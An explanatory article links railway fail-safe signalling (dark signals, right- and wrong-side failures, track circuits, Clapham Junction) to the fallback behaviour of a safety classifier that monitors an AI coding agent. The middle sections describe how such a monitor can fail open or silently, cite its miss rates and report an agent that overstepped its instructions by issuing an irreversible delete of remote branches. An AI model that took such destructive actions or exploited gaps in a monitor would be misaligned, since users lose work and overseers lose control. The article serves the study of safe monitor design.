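# Fail-safe defaults in railway signalling and in AI systems whose monitor has failed

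## What does it mean for a signal or a monitor to fail safe?

Railway signalling is the equipment and rules that keep trains apart. Engineers call signalling equipment fail-safe if the failures they expect, such as a broken wire or a lost power supply, leave trains protected, usually because the signal goes to red. Many AI developers now face a similar design problem. They let a model run commands or send messages while separate software, called a monitor, checks what the model does, and they have to decide what happens when the monitor stops working. The terms for describing that decision come from railway signalling and computer security, where some of the same words have slightly different meanings.

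Trains need signals because a driver cannot steer and cannot stop quickly. A train travelling at 110 mph (about 49 metres per second) and braking at a steady 0.7 metres per second squared, a plausible rate for a passenger train, needs v²/2a, or about 1.7 kilometres, to stop. A driver can seldom see that far, so the driver has to learn of an obstruction well before it comes into view.

Railways divide a line into block sections, each with a signal at its entrance, and normally let only one train into a section at a time. In a simple three-colour system, green means proceed and expect green or yellow at the next signal, yellow means the next signal may be red, and red means stop. A red directly after a green breaks this sequence and leaves too little room to brake. *Wrong side signalling failure at Wingfield*, a notice from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes such a failure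 in Derbyshire on 26 October 2022. An empty passenger train running on green signals came upon a red at 110 mph and could not stop before reaching it.

A signal's aspect is what it displays, and its indication is what that display tells the driver to do. The American Code of Federal Regulations similarly defines the aspect as the signal's appearance from an approaching train (*Title 49. Transportation § 49.236.703 Aspect*) and the indication as the information which that appearance conveys (*49 C.F.R. § 236.749 Indication*). A signal with a dead lamp still has an appearance (dark), so the railway has to decide in advance what a dark signal tells the driver to do. Railways usually choose the signal's most restrictive indication, which is stop for many signals and caution or a restricted speed for some.

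### What engineers mean by fail-safe

In *Fail Safe*, a paper for the Institution of Railway Signal Engineers, Hadaway (1967) remarked that every signal engineer met the term early in a career and that it had even reached film posters, but that he knew of no generally accepted definition. Hadaway, who worked for London Transport, defined it as a quality in the design of signalling equipment, and of the system around it, that "under failure conditions will provide safety for traffic".

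The discussion that evening was about how much this promised. Lieutenant-Colonel McNaughton, one of the government's inspecting officers, preferred "an acceptable standard of safety", because even inspectors could not demand absolute safety. He cited a derailment near St Helens a few months earlier, where several small defects had combined to move a set of points under a train. He regarded the installation as perfectly acceptable. A. A. Cardani had also wanted to add the word "acceptable", but decided against it because it would admit any arrangement with some claim to reliability. He instead suggested "fail to safety", for a design that makes it as likely as possible that any failure will be "in the least unsafe condition". Hadaway did not object to McNaughton's wording and asked for time to think about Cardani's.

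Cardani had the stronger argument, at least for anyone designing a fallback, because how often a thing fails and which way it fails are separate properties. An AI monitor that is available 99.9% of the time is fairly reliable, but it is still unavailable for nearly nine hours a year, and the availability figure can't be used to tell what happens during those hours.

Signal engineers now have an agreed definition of fail-safe. Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017), part of the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as "able to enter or remain in a safe state" when a failure occurs. CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the European standard for electronic signalling, uses the same definition and describes a safe state as a condition that continues to preserve safety. Somebody still has to specify which condition that is. According to a note in a more general entry,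 Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), the safe conditions need to be defined for each application.

The safe state for a train is nearly always standing still, which Hadaway considered good fortune unique to railways. Aircraft designers cannot stop the machine when a component fails, so they rely on duplicate equipment to keep it flying. There are also safe states between full operation and a complete stop, in which some functions are lost. Signalling engineers call such a state a "safe fall-back state" (Electropedia, *safe fall-back state*, 2017). This section uses the plainer term "reduced mode" for both trains and software. In reduced mode, a train might run at a lower speed, and software might be allowed to read files but not change them.

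### Right-side and wrong-side failures

Railway engineers classify signalling failures by whether they wrongly stop trains or wrongly let them proceed. A red signal in front of an empty, intact line is a right-side failure, which delays a train but harms nobody. A green signal in front of an occupied line is a wrong-side failure, which Electropedia's *wrong-side failure* (2017) defines as a failure that results in "a less restrictive condition for the movement of traffic than is appropriate".

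Good design makes right-side failures far more common than wrong-side failures. Hadaway quoted American returns for 1965 listing 28,082 false restrictive failures and 52 false proceed failures, or about 540 to one. In 1988 a stray wire at Clapham Junction in London caused a false green signal and a collision that killed 35 people. The industry then tightened its design and testing rules, but RAIB's *Wrong side failures of signalling* (2023) counts six later incidents in which staff misapplied those standards or tests and so compromised a train control system.

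A right-side failure can still make the railway less safe, as an engineer named Rogers argued in the discussion of Hadaway's paper. When signals fail to red, staff have to move trains by hand under special rules, and movements that depend on people are less safe than movements that depend on the equipment. With enough protective circuits, each of which can fail to red, the railway may become more dangerous. Electropedia's later definition, *right-side failure* (2017), can obscure this risk because it covers only failures that "cannot result in any hazard" to traffic. ERA's *Right side failure* (2023), from the European Union's rail agency, is more carefully worded and requires only that the failure should not reduce the protection the signalling normally gives.

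### A coding agent and its monitor

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools, software or machinery, rather than only answering questions. For example, when a programmer types a request, a coding agent reads files, edits code and issues shell commands (text instructions that make a computer copy, delete or send things). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding agent and the monitor the company built for it.

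Claude Code originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and many had stopped reading them closely. In auto mode, a monitor replaces the user's approval. The monitor is a second model, called a classifier, that sorts proposed actions into allowed and not allowed. File reads and edits inside the project skip this check. The classifier checks shell commands before they run, unless a narrow rule set by the user already allows them. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot persuade it to allow a bad command. A fast first pass either allows or flags each command, and a slower pass reasons through the flagged ones.

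In one of Anthropic's own incidents, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete them. The monitor, a classifier, ought to block this command because the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. This kind of checking has been the default for many users since August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced it as the starting mode for new sessions on several of the company's plans.

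Suppose the agent issues its delete command but the classifier gives no usable reply, perhaps because its server has crashed or the reply is garbled. A system that fails closed holds the command back, while one that fails open runs it unchecked. "Closed" means that nothing gets through, as with a valve or a door. Electrical usage is the reverse, since a closed circuit carries current. The system could also switch to a reduced mode, in which the agent can still read files but can't run commands until the classifier is working again.

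### "Fail-safe defaults" in computer security

Computer security has a principle called "fail-safe defaults", similar in name to the railway's. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among the eight design principles in their 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. They stated it as "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system refuses access unless a listed condition permits it, so nobody can access a file that has no rule.

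Their argument rests on which mistakes people notice. Designers of a large system will overlook some objects and get some rules wrong. If access needs explicit permission, a mistake tends to shut out someone who should have been let in, and that person complains. If the rules list only what is forbidden, a mistake tends to let in someone who should have been kept out, and in normal use nothing draws attention to it. For the same reason, the 52 false greens in the American signal figures for 1965 could well be an undercount. A false red stops a train and somebody reports it, but a false green over an empty line may pass unnoticed.

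Claude Code's monitor uses both permission and exclusion. The list of harmless tools that skip the classifier works by permission, because a tool missing from the list gets checked. The classifier's instructions also include more than twenty rules about what to block. These work by exclusion, so they don't cover a danger that was left out. Anthropic partly addresses this by also telling the classifier to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

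Glaser's principle applies when a guard is present but has no rule to follow. A dark railway signal is closer to a missing guard. A system that fails closed extends the principle to that case by treating a missing verdict as a missing permission. Saltzer and Schroeder come close to this idea in another of their eight principles, "complete mediation", which requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when a monitor is most likely to be absent.

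A system that refuses by default need not refuse in every direction. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later review of the list, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders from coming in but lets people inside get out in an emergency. The door's designer had to consider who would be on each side when something went wrong.

### A refusal, no verdict, and a wrong verdict

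Discussions of whether a monitor "fails safe" often run together three situations that call for different remedies.

A monitor that refuses a command has not failed, just as a signal has not failed when it shows red because a train is in the section ahead. Policy then determines what the agent may do next. In the design Anthropic describes, the agent receives the reason for the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer path without working around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

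When the monitor gives no verdict, the choice between failing closed, failing open and a reduced mode determines whether the failure is right-side or wrong-side. Failing closed makes the monitor's outage a right-side failure, while failing open makes it a wrong-side failure even if the next command happens to be harmless, because the protection has gone. The system also has to recognize that the missing verdict is a failure, and whether it can depends on the design. In the 1967 discussion, R. J. Post, who had left railway signalling to work on the safety of particle accelerators, described a case where this is difficult. Equipment that measures a person's radiation dose adds up a current over time, and danger arrives when the total gets high enough. A dead detector adds nothing, so its failure can be mistaken for safety. Post's remedy was to have several detectors and check that they agreed.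 A failure of the coding agent's classifier is easier to detect, since the classifier should return an answer for each command sent to it and the system can check whether one is missing.

Handing the decision to a person is a common fallback, and Rogers's warning about manual working applies to it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, but a system that switches to human approval when its classifier stops working could still be giving up most of its protection while appearing cautious.

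A wrong verdict is harder to deal with than a missing one. If a monitor returns "allow" on time and in the proper form when it should have returned "block", nothing signals the error, so this is called a silent failure. In its earlier tests, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases (about nine) in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but a false block leads to little more than a retry. Reducing one type of error tends to increase the other. The fast first pass on its own missed only 6.6% of the overstepping cases but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions.

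No default can prevent these misses, because a default takes effect only when a verdict is absent. Signalling standards use "negation" to mean forcing a system into its safe state after a fault. In CENELEC's definition, negation follows detection, so nothing triggers it until somebody or something detects the wrong verdict. A second, separate barrier can help in the meantime. Railways call the result a protected wrong-side failure, which ERA's *Protected wrong side failure* (2023) defines as one where another part of the signalling still gives acceptable protection. For the coding agent, a server that blocks the deletion of shared branches would preserve them even if the classifier wrongly allowed the command.

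## What must a driver do at a dark or faulty signal?

Rule books differ in how they tell drivers to treat a dark signal as if it showed its most restrictive indication. The New South Wales network rules have the simplest version. Under RailSafe's *NSG 606 Responding to signals and signs* (2018), drivers must treat a fixed signal as being at stop if it gives no indication, if they do not understand the indication, or if the indication is "illegal". An indication is illegal if the network does not use it, or if it conflicts with neighbouring signals or with what staff know about the line. RailSafe's *Irregular signal indications* (2024) keeps the same wording.

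Britain's Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB, 2015) told drivers to treat a faulty stop signal as being at danger (the British term for red) but a faulty distant signal as being at caution. A distant signal gives advance warning of a stop signal and cannot show stop. The board's list of faults includes a missing signal, no light at all, an unclear aspect, and a white light in place of a red, yellow or green one, which could mean that the coloured glass has broken. The current issue, RSSB's *Observing and obeying signalling indications* (2025), took effect in December 2025, and the changes the board lists for it concern other matters.

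Many American railroads share the General Code of Operating Rules. Under *GCOR* (2025), a crew that finds a light missing, a white light where a coloured one belongs, or extra coloured lights must assume that the signal is showing "the most restrictive indication it can give". Canadian crews follow almost the same rule for any signal that is "imperfectly displayed", and Transport Canada's *Signals* extends it to the absence of a signal where one usually stands. Drivers therefore have to remember where the signals are. The Canadian rules also require an engineer to stop if a crew member directing the train by hand signals disappears from view.

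The American wording is over a century old, although it was first an instruction to the people who built the equipment. Chicago and North Western Railroad's *Rules for the Government of the Operating Department* (1919), which followed a standard code the American Railway Association adopted in 1915, required apparatus that would make a signal "display its most restrictive indication" if any controlling part failed. If a signal at a junction still malfunctioned, the signalman had to stop using it and secure it in its most restrictive position. Neither measure helps when the lamp burns out, because the signal may be in the correct position and still display nothing at night, so the driver has to supply the missing indication.

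By the 1930s American engine crews evidently treated a missing light as the most restrictive indication as a matter of course. The editorial *Flashing-Light Signal Failures* contrasted them with the average motorist, who took an unlit warning signal at a level crossing as permission to proceed. A burned-out lamp was therefore a right-side failure on the railway but a wrong-side failure on the road. The lamps were much alike, but the railway had trained its drivers and could discipline them. A restrictive default of this kind depends as much on the person or machine that receives the signal as on the signal itself.

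### Why dark does not always mean stop

The rule that a dark signal means stop has exceptions, and the clearest is the distant signal. It stands at least a train's braking distance before the stop signal, so a driver who treats a dark distant signal as caution can still stop at the stop signal. Stopping at the distant signal itself would gain little, and the driver may have had no warning to start braking for it.

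Some American signals have "stop and proceed" as their most restrictive indication. Under *GCOR*, a driver stops at such a signal and then continues at restricted speed without asking permission. A driver therefore needs to know which kind of signal has gone dark, and at night two unlit signals can look the same. New South Wales avoids this problem by treating every blank signal as a stop signal, which causes some unnecessary stops.

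A partly lit signal needs a different rule because it still gives some information. In New South Wales, drivers must assume the most restrictive combination possible with the lights still showing. The state's two-light signals display one coloured light above another. Green over green means clear, green over yellow means the next signal shows at least caution, green over red means the next signal may be at stop, and red over red means stop.

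When one light of a two-light signal is out, the driver assumes the worst that the remaining light allows. If the upper light is green and the lower one is out, the missing light could have been green, yellow or red. The driver assumes red, reads the signal as green over red, and proceeds ready to find the next signal at stop. If the lower light is red and the upper one is out, the missing light could have been green or red, so the driver again assumes red and must stop.

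Canada has a similar exception. If at least one green or yellow light remains, a train may proceed, preparing to stop at the next signal and slowing through turnouts (where one track branches from another) when practicable. But if the only remaining light is a solid yellow in the bottom position, a train that was already moving at restricted speed or preparing to stop must treat the signal as "restricting", a more limited permission. The American code is stricter about a green light with no light showing below it. Unless the railroad's own instructions list that pattern as a normal aspect, the crew must assume the most restrictive indication the signal can give, which at many signals is stop.

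The Australian and Canadian rules cause less delay and seem reasonably safe if only the lamp has failed. However, the driver must know the whole table of combinations and apply it while approaching at speed. The American rule requires less reasoning and works better when a fault has affected more than the lamp.

Designers can spare drivers some of this work by choosing aspects that become more restrictive when a lamp fails. The federal regulation in FindLaw's *Aspects and indications* (2025) forbids any arrangement in which a failed lamp produces a less restrictive aspect than intended. On British signals, for example, two yellow lights mean that the next signal may show one yellow. If one lamp fails, the driver sees a single yellow and starts braking one signal too early. If the meanings were reversed, the same failure would let the train run on too fast, and the driver would have no reason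 to suspect a fault.

New South Wales has similar rules for route indicators, the displays that show a driver which track the train will take. A driver who sees a proceed light but no route indicator obeys the light, but must stop if the route indicator is the only light showing.

Semaphore signals complicate the rule because they show the same information in two ways. The driver reads the position of a pivoting arm by day and a lamp shining through coloured glass by night, and the arm still works if the lamp goes out. In New South Wales, drivers must obey the arm at an unlit semaphore after dark, and *GCOR* lets the arm govern when the crew can plainly see it. The 2015 British list makes no such exception for a signal with "no light at all", so its plain wording would require a British driver to stop.

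A signal may also be dark because the railway has taken it out of use, and stopping at every such signal would waste time. Staff in New South Wales hang a large white "X" over an unused signal or, if it stands next to a working one, cover its head or turn it away from the line. Drivers ignore signals treated in these ways. The arrangement is fail-safe because staff must deliberately mark a signal before drivers may ignore it, so forgetting the X only causes a needless stop.

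### Noticing a light that is not there

All of these rules assume that the driver notices the dark signal. At night, an unlit signal doesn't attract attention the way a red light does, and a driver who misses it has no reason to brake. Even an alert driver may notice it too late. The stopping distance from 110 mph, worked out earlier, is about 1.7 kilometres, so a driver who first recognises a dark signal from 200 metres away can follow the rule and still run about 1.5 kilometres past it.

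The usual remedy is lamp proving, in which the equipment checks that the lamp is drawing current and changes the preceding signal if it is not. The lamp's current also flows through the coil of a relay, an electrically operated switch. When the filament breaks, the current stops and the relay drops, which opens or closes other circuits. Railway Signaling's *Avoiding Light-Out Signal Failures* (1935) collected answers from signal engineers who used such relays. In another set of answers under the same title, the relay on the North Western dropped when a lamp's high-wattage filament burned out, and the preceding signal then showed "approach", meaning the driver should prepare to stop at the next signal.

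British installations often go further and hold the previous signal at danger. The train then stops at a visible red light, and the signaller can explain what lies ahead. An "approach" indication delays the train less and still provides the braking distance, but the driver has to find the dark signal without help. In either case, a working signal warns the driver in time to act, so the driver doesn't have to infer danger from a missing light.

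J. A. Johnson, in charge of signals on the Missouri-Kansas-Texas railroad, described a different solution in the 1935 collection. His staff fitted an extra yellow lamp to the mast, and the relay switched it on when the green or yellow lamp burned out. A driver who should have seen green saw yellow, which was safe and caused little delay. The emergency lamp did not replace a burned-out red lamp. Searchlight signals use a single lamp for all colours, so a contact kept the emergency lamp off when the mechanism was in the red position. Without that contact, a driver could have seen caution instead of stop when the main lamp burned out.

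Other railways tried to prevent lamps from failing. An engineer at the New York Central reported very few failures after the railway strictly inspected new lamps and ran them at reduced voltage. But reduced voltage makes a lamp dimmer and so harder to see. According to the 1930s editorial on crossing signals, a lamp at 90% of its rated voltage gives only 70% of its light, which cuts the signal's range to about 84% of normal.

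Some signals are designed to stay dark until a train approaches. A burned-out lamp can go unnoticed because the signal looks the same as a working one with no train nearby. Two American patents, both titled *Railway signaling system*, addressed this problem. One was meant to give a restrictive indication to trains approaching such a signal with a burned-out lamp. The other changed the coded current in the rails of the section behind the signal, so that what trains there received would match the failed signal's more restrictive state.

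When the equipment does not warn the driver about a faulty signal, a person must. Under RSSB's *Failure of, or work on, signalling equipment* (2024), a British signaller on a line with continuous train detection may let a train approach a signal with a defective main aspect if the signal is definitely showing danger and will stay there, or is showing the correct aspect in the correct sequence. Otherwise the signaller must first tell the driver about the defect and make sure the line is clear well beyond the signal, normally to a safety margin past the next working stop signal. If one signal in a row of signals over parallel tracks goes dark, the signaller must warn drivers on every track in that direction, presumably because a driver who sees no light on their own signal may follow the one beside it.

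Some older semaphores have a small light at the back to show that the lamp is lit and the arm is in its normal position, according to RailSafe's *NSG 600 Running signals*.

Drivers may not receive a warning about a defective signal. *Delayed repair of a defective signal*, a confidential report from the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, records a complaint that a signal's failed "A" light had waited too long for repair and that drivers were not told about defective signals when they signed on for duty. The operator confirmed the details of the defective light and said the repair was delayed because the light was above a station platform and hard to reach safely. *GCOR* has a partial safeguard for a driver who has missed a signal altogether: a crew that does not know what the previous signal indicated must move at restricted speed until the front of the train has passed the next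 one.

A signal that is lit but wrong is more dangerous, though drivers can sometimes catch the fault. If a block is occupied and its signal fails to show its most restrictive indication, *GCOR* requires the train to stop at once and the crew to warn others by radio. Canadian crews must stop and ask for instructions when a signal does not follow properly from the one before it. These rules help only when the crew can tell from something else on the line that the signal is wrong.

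### Getting past the signal

A train can't wait at a broken signal indefinitely, so rule books provide a way past it. In Britain the driver contacts the signaller, normally by radio. The 2015 rules allowed the driver to wait up to two minutes before calling if there was an obvious reason for the red light, such as another train ahead. They also required drivers to report a signalling fault immediately, even if that meant making a special stop, so that the next driver could be warned.

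Before authorising the driver to pass the signal, the signaller had to check that the line was clear, the points (the movable rails at a junction) were in position and locked, and the gates of any controlled level crossing were closed to road traffic. The signaller then told the driver why the movement was necessary and how far it could go. The driver pressed a button to override the equipment that would otherwise brake the train at a red signal, and proceeded at caution. The limit over points was generally 15 mph. The driver could not assume from a green at the next signal that the track leading up to it was clear, because that signal applied only to the track beyond it.

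American practice is similar on lines where a control operator sets the routes. The operator must know that the route is correct and free of conflicting trains before reading out a set form of words: "After stopping, (train) at (location) has authority to pass signal displaying Stop indication". The train then moves at restricted speed. Pennsylvania Railroad's *Rules for Conducting Transportation* (1956) defined this as no more than 15 mph, with the driver prepared to stop short of a train, an obstruction or a wrongly set switch, and watching for a broken rail. At the braking rate used earlier, a passenger train stops from 15 mph in about 32 metres, so the driver can rely on sight instead of the signal, though a heavy freight train needs a longer distance to stop.

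Restricted speed is one of several reduced modes. A signaller can sometimes clear a small subsidiary signal in place of the main one. In New South Wales, a proceed indication on a shunting signal shows that the points are set correctly and that no conflicting route is set, although the track ahead may be occupied. This keeps some of the equipment's checks, which would be lost if the signaller gave permission only verbally. For a failure affecting two or more consecutive signals, the 2015 British rules introduced "temporary block working". Staff locked the points by hand and stood at each end of the section, and each driver had to carry a written ticket. Only one train could be in the section at a time. With these precautions, trains could run at up to 50 mph.

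Rule books differ on what a driver who can't reach anyone should do. In 1919 a Chicago and North Western train could continue only behind a flagman until it reached a signal that showed proceed. On some lines with automatic signals, *GCOR* now lets a train whose crew cannot contact the dispatcher move 100 feet past the signal, wait five minutes and continue at restricted speed. The wait probably gives the signals time to protect the train, since *GCOR* requires the same five minutes for that purpose at hand-operated switches. Britain has become stricter. Its 2015 rules let a driver who could not contact the signaller pass one type of signal, the intermediate block home signal, without permission, but RSSB's *GERT8000-S5 Iss 9* records that this exception has been withdrawn. Better radios may have made the exception less necessary.

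The risk of these movements is hard to quantify. The American returns for 1965 list 28,082 false restrictive failures, which presumably led to a great many such movements, but the returns counted only faults, so they don't give an accident rate.

A collision at Redcar in north-east England shows one way the procedure can go wrong. According to RAIB (2025), a signaller opened a level crossing to clear a queue of road traffic and then forgot it was open. When the signaller tried to set the route for a passenger train, the signal stayed red because the interlocking (the equipment that checks points and crossings before allowing a proceed aspect) had detected the open crossing. The signaller authorised the driver to pass the red signal, and the train hit a car. RAIL magazine (2025) reported the train's speed as about 23 mph, and RAIB noted no reported injuries to passengers or staff on the train.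 The signaller had been involved in two earlier safety incidents within two years and was on an enhanced support plan.

The signal at Redcar was working and was red for a good reason, but the signaller overrode it using a procedure that is also used for broken signals. A driver cannot tell from the signal whether a fault or an open crossing is keeping it red, so safety depends on the signaller finding out which it is before giving permission to pass.

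## How do signals return to stop by themselves, and which failures defeat them?

Most signals need energy to show a proceed aspect and go to stop when they lose it. A weight, a spring or a relay makes the change, so the signal turns red even if nobody has noticed the fault. This protects well against broken wires and dead batteries, but not against a jammed moving part or a stray current that supplies energy the signal should have lost. The accidents at Abbots Ripton in 1876, Clapham Junction in 1988 and Washington in 2009 each began with one of these last two failures.

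### Weights and springs

A semaphore signal means stop when its arm is horizontal. On an upper-quadrant signal, the signalman pulls a wire to raise the arm to clear. If the wire breaks, the arm falls back to horizontal under its own weight, which Hadaway regarded as the ideal use of gravity.

A lower-quadrant arm points downwards for clear, so its own weight pulls it towards clear and something heavier has to lift it back to stop. Hadaway described a counterweight joined to the arm by a rod. He called this a compromise, because a broken rod or a displaced pin could disable it. A. A. Cardani objected that on the signals he knew, the counterweight only pulled back the wire. He said the arm returned by itself because the spectacle, the heavy iron frame that holds the coloured glasses, was cast in one piece with it on the other side of the pivot. Hadaway answered that the casting could crack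 and fall off, letting the arm drop to clear, though he agreed this was highly improbable.

Cardani was right that both designs return to stop by gravity, but fewer faults can prevent the upper-quadrant arm from doing so. Suppose the arm weighs A and its centre of gravity is a distance a from the pivot, while the spectacle weighs S and sits a distance s away on the other side. A lower-quadrant arm returns to stop only if S × s is greater than A × a. Losing the spectacle reverses the inequality, and snow on the arm reduces the margin. An upper-quadrant arm returns to stop only if A × a is greater, so the same two faults push it towards stop.

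Gravity can't return a signal arm to danger if the arm is stuck. On 21 January 1876 a snowstorm disabled the signals at Abbots Ripton, on the Great Northern main line north of Huntingdon. The arms hung inside a slot in the post when they showed clear. Snow packed the slots and froze, and ice weighed down the wires. The signalman moved the levers to danger to protect a coal train that was reversing into a siding, but the arms stayed at clear and an express from Scotland ran into the coal train. A second express, heading north, then hit the wreckage. At least 13 people died.

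The Great Northern had normally left its signals at clear and put them to danger only when something blocked the line. After the accident it reversed this practice, so that an arm frozen in its usual position would show danger. It also adopted an arm that pivoted clear of the post.

Points, unlike signals, fail safely by staying where they are, because points that move under a train can derail it. Hadaway explained that on the Underground, a lock held the movable rails in place and the machine needed power to withdraw it. A weight or spring kept the lock engaged, since vibration from a passing train might otherwise shake it loose.

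Some equipment has to move upwards to reach its safe state. A trainstop is an arm beside the track that rises when the signal is red and strikes a brake valve on any train that passes. A double coiled spring raises the arm, and power lowers it. Unlike gravity, a spring can break, but Hadaway considered a well-designed one very dependable. London Transport also fitted electrical contacts to confirm that mechanical parts had reached the right position.

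### Relays and track circuits

An electric signal relies on a relay for the same return movement. Current in the relay's coil attracts a piece of iron, the armature, which closes a set of "front" contacts and lights the green lamp. When the current stops, the armature falls, the front contacts open, and a set of "back" contacts closes and lights the red lamp. Holding the armature up takes less current than lifting it, so a stray current too weak to lift the armature may still hold it up.

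The current that controls the signal depends in turn on the track circuit. A battery at one end of a section sends current along one rail, through a relay at the other end and back along the other rail. Insulated joints separate the section from its neighbours. When a train enters, its wheels and axles give the current an easier path, and the relay drops. A dead battery, a cut wire or a metal bar lying across the rails also makes the relay drop. Rail Engineer, a British trade magazine, explains that a track circuit can therefore prove that a section is empty, but not that a train is present.

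A broken rail usually drops the relay too, since the rail is part of the circuit. A broken rail and a broken wire may look identical from the signal box, although only the broken rail can derail a train. This is a good reason to treat an unexplained red as possible evidence of danger, and it is why the Pennsylvania Railroad's restricted-speed rule required drivers to watch for a broken rail.

Track circuits do not catch every broken rail, particularly where only one of the two rails has insulated joints. Signal engineers never designed them to do so and, according to Rail Engineer, were always nervous about others relying on them for it. Britain now prefers axle counters for new schemes. Their sensors count the axles entering and leaving a section, even when the rails are under water. But they can't detect a broken rail at all, as Bruce pointed out about "wheel counters" in *Safety and Design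 of Signal Circuits* in 1939. They could not detect even a missing length of rail.

Railways that replace track circuits with axle counters get fewer false red signals but lose the track circuit's incidental ability to detect broken rails. This seems reasonable where regular ultrasonic testing finds cracks before the rail breaks, and Rail Engineer reports a dramatic fall in broken rails across the British network. Axle counters also have a restrictive default after a power failure. A counter that loses power loses its count, so it restarts showing the section as occupied, and staff must make sure the section is empty before they reset it.

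### How a track circuit can miss a train

Some current always leaks from one rail to the other through the sleepers and the stones beneath them. Rain increases the leakage, and if enough current leaks, the relay drops even when no train is there. A technician can fix this by reducing the resistance between the battery and the rails, which sends more current to the relay. But Rail Engineer warns that someone must test the circuit again once the track has dried, because it may no longer detect trains.

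A calculation with invented but plausible values shows why. A 2-volt battery feeds a 4-ohm relay, which drops out below 0.5 volts and picks up above 0.7 volts. The leakage path has a resistance of 20 ohms when the track is dry and 0.5 ohms when it is soaked. A train on lightly rusted rails also has a resistance of 0.5 ohms. If F is the feed resistance and R is the combined resistance of everything connected across the rails, the relay receives 2 × R/(F + R) volts.

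| Condition | Feed resistance of 2 ohms | Feed resistance of 0.5 ohms |
|---|---|---|
| Dry track, no train | 1.25 V: relay up | 1.74 V: relay up |
| Soaked track, no train | 0.36 V: relay down, a false red | 0.94 V: relay up |
| Dry track, train on rusty rails | 0.36 V: relay down, train detected | 0.93 V: relay up, train missed |

A soaked track and a poorly detected train have almost the same effect on this relay. The adjustment that removes the false red in wet weather also stops the relay from detecting such a train in dry weather. The technician has therefore turned a right-side failure into a wrong-side one without replacing or breaking any part.

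Rust can stop even a correctly set track circuit from detecting a train, because it insulates the wheels from the rails. Light rust is worst when dry, since moisture weakens the film and the wheels squeeze it out. Rail Engineer describes the most difficult conditions as showers with a drying wind, or a long period without trains. Crushed leaves have a similar effect, especially when a gale brings them down full of sap.

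Some improvements to trains have made detection harder. Older brakes pressed on the wheel's running surface and roughened it, which helped it cut through the film. Disc brakes leave the wheels smooth, and lighter trains press less firmly on the rails. Many modern trains therefore carry a device that induces a voltage between wheel and rail to break through the film. Railways can also use rails with a strip of stainless steel on top, or send high-voltage pulses through the track circuit, a remedy Bruce described in 1939. Hadaway mentioned the simpler remedy of scheduling regular trains over little-used track to keep it clean. He added that there might be a case for removing a connection used so rarely that it rusted.

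### Two ways to wire the same signal

Hadaway compared an ordinary signal circuit, which needs energy to show green, with one he had drawn as an exercise. He drew the second as if he were a designer who knew nothing about failing safe and wanted only to save power. Because a signal shows green most of the time, this designer would energise the relay only for red and the track circuits only when a train was present. R. J. Post recalled Hadaway saying the second circuit was hard to draw because he kept including fail-safe features by habit.

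The faults below have nearly opposite effects on the two circuits.

| Fault | Energy needed to show green | Energy needed to show red |
|---|---|---|
| Broken wire to the signal relay | Relay drops: red | Relay cannot pick up: false green |
| Lost supply to the relay, lamps still powered | Relay drops: red | Relay cannot pick up: false green |
| Lost supply to everything | Signal dark, spring raises the trainstop | Signal dark, trainstop cannot rise |
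| False feed (stray current reaches the relay) | Relay stays up: false green | Relay picks up: red |
| Relay sticks when it should move | No false green, because the track relays also cut off the green lamp | False green |

The power-saving circuit is better in only one row. Hadaway called it quite impracticable but credited it with this "very great merit." Engineers accept the ordinary circuit's vulnerability to stray currents because they expect broken wires and failed supplies far more often. Software designers make a similar judgment when they let other parts of a system run only while a program keeps sending a signal.

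*Use of Signalling Relays* (2018), a report from the International Union of Railways (UIC), gives failure rates that support this bet. The daily chance of a broken wire is put at 5 in a billion, and that of a stray positive voltage at 0.5 in a billion. In the report's example, a simple circuit needs current to release a signal and operates 100 times a day. Each day it has about 1.4 chances in a million of failing to release the signal and 0.2 in a million of releasing it wrongly, so the safe failure is about seven times as likely. If the circuit needed current to show red, the dangerous failure would be more likely by the same arithmetic.

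Nearly all of the dangerous failures in the seven-to-one ratio come from a relay armature that sticks when it should drop. In relays designed to make this negligible, the dangerous figure falls to about one in a billion and the ratio rises to 1,400 to one. The underlying rates came from laboratory tests about 40 years before the report, and UIC considers it reasonable to divide the relay rates by ten given newer field data.

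Records from working railways are harder to interpret. The American returns for 1965 amount to one failure for every six miles of track and one false proceed for every 3,300 miles, the ratio of about 540 to one given earlier. Hadaway printed a ratio of 4,600 to one, which does not follow from his counts. He used it to estimate that London Transport would have a wrong-side failure about once every nine years, and thought this roughly agreed with other evidence. At 540 to one, the estimate would be about one a year.

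### A stray wire at Clapham Junction

The false green at Clapham Junction is an example of the failure in the table that the ordinary circuit guards against poorly. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), the official inquiry's report, traced it to a single wire that a technician should have removed.

On Sunday 27 November 1988 British Rail replaced an old signal with a new one, WF138. The new signal's relay received its current through the contacts of two other relays in series, one for each of the two track sections beyond the signal. A train in either section would drop that section's relay, cut off the current and turn the signal red. An old wire ran from a fuse to the point between the two contacts. A technician disconnected it at the relay but left it attached to the fuse, with the loose end still close to its old terminal.

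On the morning of 12 December the loose end was touching the terminal, so current bypassed the first contact. A train in the first section dropped that section's relay as it should, but the signal kept showing a proceed aspect. It turned red only when the train reached the second section.

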